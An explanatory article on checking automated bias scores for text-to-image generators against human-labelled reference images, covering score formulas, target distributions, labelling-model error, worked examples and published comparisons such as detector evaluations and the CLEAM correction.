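# Checking automated bias scores for image generators against human-labelled reference images

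## How bias scores are computed and what reference images are for

A text-to-image generator produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, skin tone or age, but the picture has to show someone, and over many pictures one group often dominates. To audit a generator for this, researchers produce hundreds or thousands of images and compute a bias score, which is meant to measure how unevenly groups appear or how strongly the images depict a stereotype. A separate labelling model, rather than a person, usually assigns attributes to each image, and its mistakes affect the score. Reference images, also called anchor images, have attributes that are known in advance, from people's labels or from how the set was put together. Auditors can compute the score on these images and compare it with the known attributes.

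### From a prompt to a score

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical audit into writing prompts, generating several images for each prompt, and evaluating the images. Evaluation involves filtering the images, classifying them and calculating a score. Suppose an auditor enters "a photo of a doctor" 20 times. The prompt is neutral because it names no gender, so any gender imbalance in the images comes from the generator.

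Two of the 20 pictures are unclear images, meaning that people cannot tell the attribute from them. One shows a doctor from behind, and the other shows a crowd around a bed. Unclear images are common. Lyu and colleagues wrote "one real person" into every prompt to prevent them, but their annotators still found about 12% of 6,000 images unclear. Bansal, Yin and colleagues left such images out of the count in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022). *BiasIG*, a benchmark by Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), has the labelling model try again after an "unknown" and discards the image if the second attempt also fails. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a written sentence, has no "unknown" option in its simplest use and always returns the best match among the sentences it is given. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison,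 it filtered out none of the unclear images.

The other 18 images each need a label. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, list the usual methods. Some auditors run a classifier on the face. Others have CLIP compare the image with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and take the closer sentence, or put a question about the person's gender to a model that answers questions about pictures. A few rely on human annotators throughout. Suppose that people look at the 18 clear doctors and see 12 men and 6 women. The group shares are 67% and 33%, and the signed score of the prompt is

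signed score = (men − women) / (men + women) = (12 − 6) / 18 = 0.33

The score is −1 when every image shows a woman, 0 when men and women appear in equal numbers, and +1 when every image shows a man. If a labelling model had counted the two doctors of unclear gender as men, the score would have been (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.40. The direction of the scale is a convention, and *DALL-Eval* (2022), an early benchmark, reverses it by counting men as −1 and women as +1.

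Signed scores cancel when an auditor averages them over prompts. Take a second invented run, "a photo of a nurse", with 12 clear images, 2 of men and 10 of women, and a signed score of −0.67. The mean of the two scores is −0.17, which looks like a slight lean towards women in a generator that follows both stereotypes. Auditors who want a single figure for a generator therefore drop the sign first:

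average absolute score = (1/k) × Σ |men − women| / (men + women), summed over k prompts

This gives 0.50 for the doctor and the nurse. Lyu and colleagues, using human labels, obtained 0.752 for the open generator Stable Diffusion XL over 100 prompts, meaning that about 88% of clear images showed the same gender on the average prompt. Bansal and colleagues add up all the differences and divide by the total number of clear images. Their version gives 14/30, or 0.47, for the invented pair, which is lower because the doctor prompt has more clear images and so counts for more. Both versions ignore the direction of the bias, so a generator that drew only women as doctors and only men as nurses would get the same score as one that did the reverse.

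The third common formula, the parity gap, works for any number of groups:

parity gap = (1/n) × Σ |measured share − target share|, summed over n groups

The doctor run has a gap of 0.17 when the target is equal shares. With two groups and that target, the gap is always half the size of the signed score. *DALL-Eval* used this measure and called it mean absolute deviation. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a method of making generators less skewed, with two categories for gender and five for race. Gaps for different attributes are not comparable, because the maximum shrinks as groups are added. A generator that always draws the same group has a gap of 0.50 with two groups, 0.32 with five and 0.18 with ten. A gap of 0.17 is therefore about a third of the maximum for gender, but close to the maximum on the ten-step skin-tone scale of *DALL-Eval*, where Stable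 Diffusion got 0.17.

### The target distribution

Each of these formulas needs a target distribution, the group proportions that count as unbiased. The parity gap includes this target explicitly. The signed and absolute scores include it implicitly, because they reach zero only at equal numbers of men and women, so using them means choosing equal shares as the target. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes comparison with a specified reference as common practice. Audits differ in which reference they use. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes demographic parity, which requires equal shares regardless of real-world proportions, from proportional representation, which requires shares that match census or workforce statistics.

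The choice of target can reverse the conclusion about bias. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion with both equal shares and US workforce data. The labelling model classified 80–88% of the pilots from the three older versions as men. That is 30 to 38 percentage points away from equal shares, a strong bias. But women make up only 9% of pilots in the workforce data, so compared with the workforce, the same images overrepresent women by 3 to 11 points.

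To set a workforce target for "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to combine janitors (about 29% women) with maids and housekeepers (about 89%), and settled on 46%. Luo and colleagues use world population figures for general prompts and US workforce figures for occupations, and describe both as practical proxies, not universal targets. They also compute their score differently, treating the measured and target shares as vectors and rescaling the cosine of the angle between them so that 1 is a perfect match. This scale is compressed, so a generator that drew only men would still score 0.85 against a target of equal shares of men and women.

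### Scores that do not count people

*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) calls the scores above classification-based, as distinct from embedding-based. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image in a model, and images with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generates images from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a child studying astronomy", and again with masculine and feminine words in place of "child". The association of a neutral image is its average similarity to the masculine images minus its average similarity to the feminine ones, so similarities of 0.80 and 0.77 would give 0.03. The test then subtracts the mean association for one concept from that for another, say family from careers, and divides by the standard deviation to get an effect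 size. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and careers against family came out at 0.64. The target is a difference of zero, so a generator that drew men equally often for both concepts could meet it, however often that was. The design is based on a 2017 test for word embeddings, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists later versions for image encoders, speech and video. One of them, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), tests whether its method finds bias where it should by reproducing associations that psychologists had already documented.

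Another family of metrics uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, as a judge. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two such models rate from 0 to 5 how strongly each image showed a given stereotype. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) computes a "Social Stereotype Index" from a written rubric applied by GPT-4o; a manual check found the labels about 88% accurate. A judge can cover stereotypes about clothing or setting that a head count misses. Its ratings still need a reference point, either the bottom of the scale or other images. To decide which prompts to keep, Dai and colleagues compared each neutral image with one whose prompt named the stereotypical attribute and one whose prompt named the opposite. If these three images are rated 4, 5 and 1 respectively, the neutral image is 3 points from the opposite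 and 1 point from the stereotype, so its lean towards the stereotype is 3 − 1 = 2.

### Three kinds of reference images

The first kind is a human-labelled sample of the generator's own output. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one of the two authors labelled 50 images. Gaintseva and colleagues had two annotators label 600, and Lyu and colleagues had two annotators label all 6,000. The main advantage of such a sample is that it has the same style and defects as the images under audit, but it also has the same skew. The doctor run, for example, has 12 men but only 6 women on whom to test the labelling model. If a prompt yields almost no women, measuring how well the model labels them would take a very large sample.

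A set assembled to be balanced avoids that shortage. Luo and colleagues built a validation set of 1,000 generated images covering all their categories of race, sex and age, had ten annotators check the attributes, and used the set to choose a labelling model. CLIP labelled sex correctly in 87% of the images but age in only 38%, while the model they eventually trained for the task got 100% and 95%. They used the set to measure accuracy, but if the groups in such a set match the target proportions, it can also be used to test the bias score, which should show no bias. Whether a set is balanced again depends on the target. A set with equal numbers of male and female nurses falls 37 points short of the 87% women in the US workforce data.

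The third option is to name the attribute in the prompt, as in "a photo of a female doctor", and treat it as the label. This requires no annotation, so Gaintseva and colleagues could use 300 such images per profession, with a target share of 100% for the gender in the prompt. But the generator may not draw the requested attribute. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, one judge found the requested attribute in 72% of images when the request agreed with the stereotype and in 48% when it went against it. The prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every image that Dai and colleagues sampled. Such images therefore need a human check before they can serve as references for a labelling model. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) reports a human check of 100 images for each combination of race and gender. CLIP's gender labels matched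 the human labels closely enough that the paper suggests using CLIP to catch faulty images.

### Measuring agreement with people

For the 18 clear doctors, a labelling model might label all 12 men correctly but label 2 of the 6 women as men. Per-image agreement, the share of images on which the model and people give the same label, is then 16/18, or 89%. Class accuracy, which is calculated separately for each group, is 100% for men and 67% for women. The model's labels add up to 14 men and 4 women, which gives a signed score of 0.56, compared with 0.33 from the human labels. The score error is the difference between the two, which is 0.22 when calculated from the unrounded scores. If the model had instead mislabelled one man and one woman, per-image agreement would still be 89%, but the score error would be zero because the two mistakes cancel.

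High agreement is also easy to reach when one group dominates. A model that gave every doctor the label "man" would agree with people on 12 of 18 images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions that labeller actually used. People used "man" for 12 of the 18 images and the model for 14, so both would say "man" by chance in 0.67 × 0.78 = 0.52 of cases, and both "woman" in 0.33 × 0.22 = 0.07. Expected agreement is therefore 0.59, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.73. Kappa is 0 for the model that always answers "man". Researchers also compute kappa between two people to check how reliable the reference labels are. Lyu and colleagues report 0.86 for their annotators, who also had to decide which images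 were unclear. In *EquiSteer* the two annotators reached at least 0.98 on gender but only 0.71 to 0.73 on race, so reference labels for race are considerably less reliable than those for gender, even setting aside whether appearance can determine such labels at all.

Accuracy for each class is usually the most useful statistic to ask for, because overall accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, one CLIP-based tool correctly labelled 78% of the clear images it kept, but its accuracy was 96% for men and 37% for women.

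### Four possible outcomes

An auditor can build a small balanced reference set from the doctor run by keeping the 6 women and any 6 of the 12 men. The labelling model described above would classify 8 of these images as men and 4 as women, giving a signed score of 0.33 when the correct score is 0. This false alarm is one of four possible outcomes of checking a metric against a set of reference images.

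| | Reference images show bias | Reference images show no bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric reports bias** | Both find bias, though the sizes may differ (0.56 against 0.33 in the doctor run) | False alarm (0.33 on six men and six women) |
| **Metric reports no bias** | Missed bias (3 of the 12 male doctors labelled as women would give 9 and 9, a score of 0) | Both find none, either because the labels are right or because opposite mistakes cancel |

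Sorting a result into this table requires a cut-off, but Smith and colleagues find that most audits measure the distance to a target without setting one. The cut-off for an absolute score or a parity gap cannot be zero, because sampling variation alone gives even a perfectly balanced generator a positive average, called its chance level.

Researchers differ over how much checking a metric needs. Gupta and Brown, like Luo and colleagues, rely on the labelling model's agreement with people on individual images. Lyu and colleagues compare the final bias score with one computed from human labels, and redesign the metric where the two differ. A stricter requirement is that a metric must score balanced reference images as unbiased before anyone trusts its findings of bias. Wan and colleagues relay the objection that appearance alone should not determine a person's gender. If that is right, human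 labels cannot simply be treated as the truth.

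## The view that agreement with people on single images is enough

Many auditors measure per-image agreement on a sample and, if it is high, trust the bias score without checking it separately. Gupta and Brown did this with 50 images, but the reasoning behind this approach is better than the small sample suggests.

### Why few wrong labels mean a small score error

Suppose a labelling model sorts 1,000 images into men and women and disagrees with people on 40 of them. At worst, all 40 mistakes go the same way, say women labelled as men. The share of men is then 4 percentage points too high. Opposite mistakes cancel, so no other mix can do worse:

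|measured share − human share| ≤ 1 − per-image agreement

At 96% agreement, the signed score can be off by up to 0.08, twice the share of wrong labels, because it is a difference between two shares. The parity gap can be off by up to 0.04 with two groups and 0.016 with five, because a wrong label changes the counts of only two groups and the formula averages over all of them.

This limit is the best argument for the view. It holds whichever group the labelling model gets wrong and however skewed the generator is, and it applies to every score that counts labels. It requires only that the agreement rate is known for the images that go into the score.

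### The argument from implausible error

An auditor can also use the same arithmetic in reverse, to calculate how inaccurate the labels would have to be to produce the reported bias from unbiased images.

Gupta and Brown found 76.4% men among their 8,000 Stable Diffusion images, using labels from DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis tool. One of the two authors then labelled 50 images chosen at random from the full set of 8,100, which included 100 from OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and agreed with DeepFace on 48. They concede that a single reviewer and 50 images make a weak validation, but argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain a 76.4% majority.

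They don't calculate that size, but it can be worked out. If half the images really showed women, DeepFace must have mislabelled 26.4 of every 100 images, all of them images of women labelled as men. Its class accuracy for women would be 47%, and its per-image agreement 73.6%. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain 48 or more matches only about once in 26,000 samples, so even this small check rules the explanation out. Without the check, the argument would be much weaker, because some labelling models are that inaccurate. The CLIP-based tool in Lyu and colleagues' comparison labelled only 37% of women correctly.

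Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, apply the argument to a change between prompts, and use accuracy for each class instead of overall agreement. They produced 56,000 faces with eight generators, using a neutral portrait prompt and six others that each named an emotion. A classifier called FairFace labelled the faces. On average across the generators, it classed about 58% of the neutral faces as men, compared with 74% of the sad ones. To check whether FairFace was mistaking sad women for men, the researchers generated another 4,000 faces for each emotion and used the gender, race and age named in the prompt as labels. FairFace classified nearly all the men correctly and, depending on the emotion, 97% to 100% of the women.

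FairFace would have had to label nearly four in ten women as men to produce the whole rise from 58% to 74%. An error rate of 3% among women would add only about 1 percentage point.

The argument about race is weaker. The measured share of White faces rose from 49% under the neutral prompt to 81% under the prompt for disgust. FairFace recognised 70% of White faces under happiness and 80% under disgust. Wei and colleagues conclude that it does not inflate the White count under negative emotions, but if it recognises more of the White faces under disgust, it will count more of them even when the generator draws the same number. If it also recognised 70% of White faces under the neutral prompt, this change alone would raise a measured 49% to 56%. That leaves about 25 points unexplained, so the shift is probably real, though smaller than reported.

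### What two larger checks measured

In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators still draw people in stereotyped ways when the prompt puts them somewhere unrelated to their job. GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, labelled 66,240 images for 30 attributes, from gender to camera framing. To check these labels, three annotators looked at 1,200 images covering ten occupations, three kinds of setting and four generators. Their consensus matched the automated labels on 82.6% of answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.822. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.912.

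This check is much larger than Gupta and Brown's, but it uses sets of ten images rather than single images. For each set, the annotators chose the dominant label for each of 23 questions and moved a slider to show how many of the ten images matched it. Two labellers can agree that a set is mostly male even if one counts nine men and the other six.

The kappa is also less informative about gender than it looks. Kappa and raw agreement are almost identical, which is possible only if the agreement expected by chance was about 2%. For a question with two common answers, such as gender, it is usually 50% or more. The kappa must therefore pool labels from many questions, so a labelling model could score well overall while labelling one attribute badly.

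A second test by Kolli and colleagues measured each attribute separately. They named an attribute in the prompt, as in "a photo of a male bartender", and checked whether GPT-5-mini reported it. For gender, it did so in 99.3% to 100% of images, depending on the generator. For skin tone, the figure was 100% for Qwen-Image, about 73% for two versions of Stable Diffusion and 50% for FLUX.1. Some of these failures may have occurred because the generator didn't follow the prompt. Whatever the cause, the pooled kappa of 0.822 is little help in judging how far to trust a comparison of skin tone between generators.

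Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) used no human labels for their check in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. They needed a model to label faces so they could test a way to vary the gender and race of each person in a group picture. They prompted two generators for groups whose members all had the same gender and race, such as "a group of three Black women". They kept the images in which a face detector found the right number of faces, leaving 1,832 face crops.

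| Labelling model | Gender correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| CLIP | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepFace | 92.7% | 87.7% |

The three models also agreed closely with one another, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with people because different models can make the same mistakes. Faces from prompts that name the attribute may also be easier to label than faces from neutral prompts. The comparison is still useful for choosing a labelling model. DeepFace, which Gupta and Brown used, did clearly worse than the other two.

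### What 50 images can establish

Gupta and Brown report 96% agreement without an interval. The Wilson interval suits a small sample with few errors, because it never goes above 100%, whereas the simpler textbook interval would run from 91% to 101% here. For an observed agreement p in n images, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 48 of 50 images this gives 0.927 ± 0.062, or 86.5% to 98.9%. The true share of wrong labels could therefore be 13.5%, more than three times the 4% in the sample.

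The next table applies both error rates to Gupta and Brown's results in the worst case, where every mistake inflates the reported figure. When that figure is a difference between two versions of Stable Diffusion, the worst case is that mistakes on one version go in the opposite direction from mistakes on the other.

| Result | Reported | Lowest value with 4% wrong labels | Lowest value with 13.5% wrong labels |
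|---|---|---|---|
| Men in all images | 76.4% | 72.4% | 62.9% |
| Men in ten occupations held mostly by women | 57.6% | 53.6% | 44.1% |
| Men in Stable Diffusion XL minus men in 3 Medium | 10.9 points | 2.9 points | −16.1 points |
| Men in Stable Diffusion XL minus men in 1.5 | 4.0 points | −4.0 points | −23.0 points |

The main result holds in both columns. The second result is one of the paper's most striking, since it means the generators drew mostly men even for a group of jobs that includes nurse, librarian and hair stylist. Gupta and Brown call it statistically overwhelming, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²². But that p-value accounts only for sampling variation and is calculated as if every label were correct. If 13.5% of the labels are wrong, the majority could be women. At the 7.3% error rate that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured for DeepFace on images from other generators,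 the share of men could be as low as 50.3%. The check also provides less evidence for this result than for the main one, because only about half of the 50 images would have come from these occupations.

A larger check would have helped. If 480 of 500 images from these ten occupations had matched, the interval's lower bound would have been 93.9%, and the share of men would have been at least 51.5% even after allowing for wrong labels. Gupta and Brown limit their argument to gaps of 26 points or more and advise caution with results near 50%.

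### Where small errors matter

When a set of images is nearly balanced, a few mistakes in the same direction can cause a false alarm. In a balanced set of 100 images, labelling four women as men gives 96% agreement but a signed score of 0.08 instead of 0. A larger sample of generated images would make this false alarm look more certain, because sampling error shrinks while the labelling error stays the same.

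A similar problem arises with rare groups. Wei and colleagues found that young Black women made up 1.3% of the neutral faces on average, against 5.3% expected from world population figures. FairFace would have to miss three in four of them to account for that gap, which is implausible. The researchers also multiplied each generator's shares of young, female and Black faces to estimate how many young Black women it would draw if the three attributes were unrelated. For Qwen-Image, the estimate was 2.1% and the measured share was 1.7%, which they read as a sign that the generator suppresses the combination. But among 1,000 images, that is a difference of only four faces, 17 instead of 21. Four wrong labels could produce it, and so could chance, so even 99.6% agreement with people would not be enough to confirm suppression.

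Comparisons between generators depend on whether the labelling model makes the same mistakes on each. If it does, most of the error cancels. Suppose instead that two generators both draw 75% men and that the labelling model gets all the men right, but recognises 96% of the women from the first generator and only 80% from the second, perhaps because the second has a less photographic style. The measured shares of men are then 76% and 80%. Per-image agreement is 99% for the first generator and 95% for the second, or 97% overall, which is higher than in Gupta and Brown's check. Yet the 4-point difference, the same size as the one they report between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, comes entirely from labelling errors. Their 50 images included about a dozen from each version, far too few to tell 99% from 95%. They do raise the issue for GPT-image-1, whose images were twice as wide and tall as the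 others, and say resolution may explain some of the difference.

The same condition applies to comparisons before and after a change. Wei and colleagues, who also rated how attractive the faces were, note that a bias in the classifier cancels out unless it depends on the prompt. In their data, the bias probably did depend on the prompt. On real photographs, the attractiveness model mislabelled 24% of middle-aged faces and 8% of young ones. The prompt for anger raised the share of faces aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%, which at these error rates would add about 7 wrong labels per 100 images. The share of faces rated unattractive rose by 13.9 points, and the extra errors would account for about half of that rise if they all fell into that category. Wei and colleagues call their comparisons between age groups and between men and women indicative, not definitive.

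The share of images filtered out can also change with the prompt. Wei and colleagues replaced images in which the software found no face. For one generator, Wan2.1, these made up 1.8% of images under the neutral prompt but 29.1% under the fear prompt, often because people covered their faces with their hands. Even if FairFace is accurate on the remaining images, we can't tell from that who was in the ones they replaced.

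Tests of bias-reduction methods often measure modest improvements, so the choice of labelling model matters a great deal. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured gender skew with what amounts to the absolute signed score over all faces. Their method lowered it from 0.608 to 0.504 on the generator FLUX.1-Dev. If FairFace was as accurate on these images as on the 1,832 crops, each score is within 0.006 of the correct value and the improvement is real. With DeepFace's error rate, each score could be off by 0.146, which is more than the improvement of 0.104, so the improvement might not be real.

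As a rule of thumb, labelling error does not explain a departure from the target that is larger than the highest plausible share of wrong labels plus an allowance for sampling variation. A difference between two sets of images must exceed the sum of the highest plausible shares for each set, unless separate checks show that the labelling model errs in the same way on both.

### Checking images on both sides of the metric's verdict

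Which images people check matters as well as how many. An auditor checking whether a metric's findings are real may look only at cases where it found bias. This can expose false alarms but not bias the metric missed.

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* uses a score that compares the embeddings of, say, 30 videos of doctors with those of videos of men and women, so no single video gets a label that people could confirm. Annotators counted the men in each set, and the researchers checked whether the score indicated bias in the same direction as the counts. They report that it did for the occupations and awards where the score showed significant bias, but they give no rate of agreement.

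Such a check would miss a problem described elsewhere in the paper. For doctors, engineers and software developers, people saw men in more than 27 of 30 videos, but the score showed only small to medium bias. For doctors it was −0.04, practically zero. The researchers attribute this to features such as work clothes, which affected the embeddings along with gender. When they compared the doctor videos with videos of male and female doctors, the effect size rose above 0.8.

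For scores that count labels, checking both sides also allows an estimate of the correct share. Suppose a labelling model finds 100 women in 1,000 images of pilots. The share of women that people would see is

human share = (share labelled as women × fraction of those that are women) + (share labelled as men × fraction of those that are women)

A reviewer checks 50 images labelled as women and 50 labelled as men, and finds 48 correct labels in each group. The images labelled as women make up 10% of the full set, and 96% of them show women, which contributes 0.10 × 0.96 = 9.6%. The images labelled as men make up the other 90%, and 4% of them show women, which contributes 0.90 × 0.04 = 3.6%. The total is 13.2% women, about a third more than the 10% given by the model's labels, even though 96% of the labels were correct in each group. A reviewer who checked only the images labelled as women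 would have estimated 9.6% and concluded that the model's count was slightly too high.

A random sample of 50 would include only about five images labelled as women. Drawing a fixed number from each side avoids this, but the auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each side, as the formula does. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the 900 images labelled as men. Two errors in 50 are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 1% to 13%, which over 900 images means between about 10 and about 120 missed women. Any further checking should therefore focus on the images labelled as men.

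## The view that the score itself must match and be corrected

High agreement with human labels on individual images limits a bias score's error only for the images included in the score. Many audits discard some images before computing the score, which can distort it even if every remaining label is right. Some researchers therefore compare the bias score with one computed from human labels on the same images. If the two differ, they either rebuild the metric or estimate its error and correct for it.

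### Seven detectors compared with human labels

Lyu and colleagues compared seven automated detectors in this way. A detector consists of a labelling model and any rule it uses to discard unsuitable images. The 6,000 test images came from three open generators: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Each generated 20 images per prompt. Of the 100 prompts, 40 named a profession, 30 a personality trait, 10 an activity, 10 an object and 10 a place.

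The two annotators labelled the images independently, then discussed any they disagreed on. If they still couldn't agree, the image counted as unclear. By their final count, 63.5% of the images showed men, 24.0% showed women, and the rest were unclear. SDXL produced the most unclear images (18.3%) and SD3 the fewest (7.2%).

The next table compares the average absolute scores from the human labels with those from the detectors. Dreamlike's images showed men and women in fairly similar numbers overall (49% and 39%), but its score from the human labels is high (0.631) because many prompts produced only one gender. For example, all its firefighters were men and all its nurses were women.

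| Detector | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike | Clear images kept | Accuracy on clear images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 | – | – |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 | 100% | 95.5% |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 19.1% | 98.2% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.718 | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 | 63.7% | 96.6% |
| Face++ | 0.768 | no labels | 0.594 | 97.9% | 91.6% |
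| MiVOLO | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 | 98.4% | 95.8% |

CLIP-Prob, the detector with the most accurate labels, made the largest error. It scored Dreamlike at 0.801, which is 26.95% too high, and so ranked it as more biased than SD3. According to the human labels, Dreamlike was clearly the least biased of the three generators. Plain CLIP also got the ranking wrong by putting SD3 ahead of SDXL.

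### How accurate labels produced a wrong score

CLIP-Prob discards images without a detectable face, then those where CLIP's confidence in its gender label is below 90%. The researchers who introduced it had reported 98% agreement with people, and Lyu and colleagues found almost exactly that. But this accuracy covers only the images that CLIP-Prob keeps. It discarded 4,244 clear images (80.9%), leaving a recall of 19%. About 1,000 clear images remained for 300 combinations of prompt and generator, or roughly three for each.

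Such small samples inflate an absolute score. Suppose CLIP-Prob kept three of the 18 clear doctors (12 men and 6 women) at random and labelled all three correctly. The absolute score could then only be 0.33 or 1, and its average over all possible choices of three doctors would be 0.53, compared with 0.33 for the full 18.

The filter does not seem to have favoured one gender overall. CLIP-Prob's accuracy was 99.7% for men, 94.3% for women and 98.2% for both together, which implies that about 72% of the clear images it kept showed men, compared with 73% of all clear images. The excess bias therefore arose within individual prompts. The most likely reason is small samples, though the filter may also have kept the most stereotypical images for each prompt.

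BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, had a milder version of the same problem. It gave a usable answer for 64% of the clear images and 62% of the unclear ones, so it discarded clear images almost as often as unclear ones. Its scores were too high for all three generators.

Keeping every image causes a different error. If 60 of 100 images show men, 20 show women and 20 are unclear, the signed score of the clear images is (60 − 20) / 80 = 0.50. A labelling model that gets every clear image right but splits the unclear ones evenly between men and women gives a score of (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.40. CLIP, which labels every image, underestimated the bias of all three generators, and its error was largest for SDXL, which had the most unclear images.

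### When errors on single prompts cancel

MiVOLO, a model trained to recognise age and gender, came closest to the human scores, with errors of 0.93%, −1.92% and −2.85%. But when Lyu and colleagues compared the signed scores prompt by prompt, MiVOLO was off by an average of 0.158 for SDXL, 0.073 for SD3 and 0.209 for Dreamlike. FairFace's average errors were smaller for all three generators, at 0.092, 0.053 and 0.108.

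Errors on different prompts can cancel in the overall score even when they all go in the same direction. If a labelling model counts three of the six female doctors as men, the signed score for the doctor prompt rises from 0.33 to 0.67. If it also counts two of the ten female nurses as men, the signed score for the nurse prompt rises from −0.67 to −0.33. Each score is off by 0.33, but the average absolute score is 0.50 with or without these errors.

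MiVOLO's mistakes fit this pattern. It labelled 99% of men correctly but only 81% of women, which raises the absolute score of prompts that mostly yield men and lowers it for prompts that mostly yield women. Scores change more for prompts that yield many women, because there are more chances to mislabel a woman. But about three quarters of the prompt and generator combinations leaned towards men, so many small increases could offset fewer large decreases.

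MiVOLO would suit an auditor who wants one figure for each generator, but it would be a poor choice for listing the professions with the strongest bias. The comparison with human labels has to use the same level of detail as the results the auditor plans to report.

### What the repaired detector changed

Lyu and colleagues built a new detector, CLIP-Enhance, from the parts that had worked. It discards images in which a face detector finds no clear face. A second model finds the people in the image, and CLIP-Enhance discards the image if the second-largest figure has more than half the area of the largest. It crops each remaining image to the main person and uses CLIP to label the crop.

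The new detector removed 83% of the unclear images, compared with 72% for FairFace, and kept 97.5% of the clear ones. Its score errors were 0.53% for SDXL, −1.23% for SD3 and −0.47% for Dreamlike. Its average errors on single prompts were 0.065, 0.048 and 0.073, respectively. For SD3, FairFace's score was closer to the human score than the new detector's was.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the design works, because Lyu and colleagues tested the new detector on the same 6,000 images that they used to diagnose the faults of the older ones. CLIP-Enhance still labels men more accurately (99%) than women (92%), so better filtering has not removed the tendency to overcount men.

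### Correcting the count and leaving the labels alone

An auditor who knows how often a labelling model errs on each group can correct the group shares without changing any labels. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, brought this approach to image generators as CLEAM. They collected about 9,000 images each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two face generators that take no text prompt, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Four people labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label.

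People labelled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women, and a classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% labelled 61.0% as women. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, which Teo and colleagues report as an error of 4.98% relative to the human count. Their correction raised the estimate to 63.8% and reduced the relative error to 0.62%.

A less accurate classifier, which recognised 80% of women and 92% of men, labelled 53.2% of the same set as women. An auditor who trusted it would have thought StyleGAN2 was nearly gender-balanced.

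To derive the correction, let p be the share of women that people see, a the class accuracy for women and b the class accuracy for men. Images labelled as women include the women that the model recognises, a share of p·a, and the men that it mistakes for women, a share of (1 − p)(1 − b). The measured share p̂ is the sum:

p̂ = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Collecting the terms with p gives p̂ = (1 − b) + p(a + b − 1), and solving for p gives the corrected share:

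p = (p̂ − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 images show women, and the model correctly labels 80% of the women and 95% of the men. It labels 240 of the women and 35 of the 700 men as women, so the measured share of women is 27.5%. The correction gives (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30, the correct share. The signed score falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

The same labelling model can make the uncorrected share too high or too low. In this example, the share would be right if 20% of the images showed women, because mistakes about men and women would then cancel out. The model overcounts women when their true share is below 20% and undercounts them when it is above 20%. With the Stable Diffusion prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", people saw 18.6% women and CLIP counted 20.3%. CLIP labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men correctly in the test that Teo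 and colleagues used to measure its accuracy. But men made up 81% of the images from this prompt, so a 2.5% error rate among them added about two points to the share of women.

Errors of this size don't always matter. When the prompt ended in "a person" instead of "an individual", the share of women rose by 36 points to 54.8%, a change large enough to see without correcting the score.

### Comparisons between generators

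Teo and colleagues conclude that labelling errors cast doubt on earlier reports of fairer generators. One method had reported an improvement of 2.35%, and later methods had added 0.75% and 0.32%, all less than the 4.98% error of the best classifier they tested on the two face generators. But most of the error cancels in a comparison if the class accuracies are the same for both generators. The formula for the measured share gives the exact relation:

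p̂₁ − p̂₂ = (a + b − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

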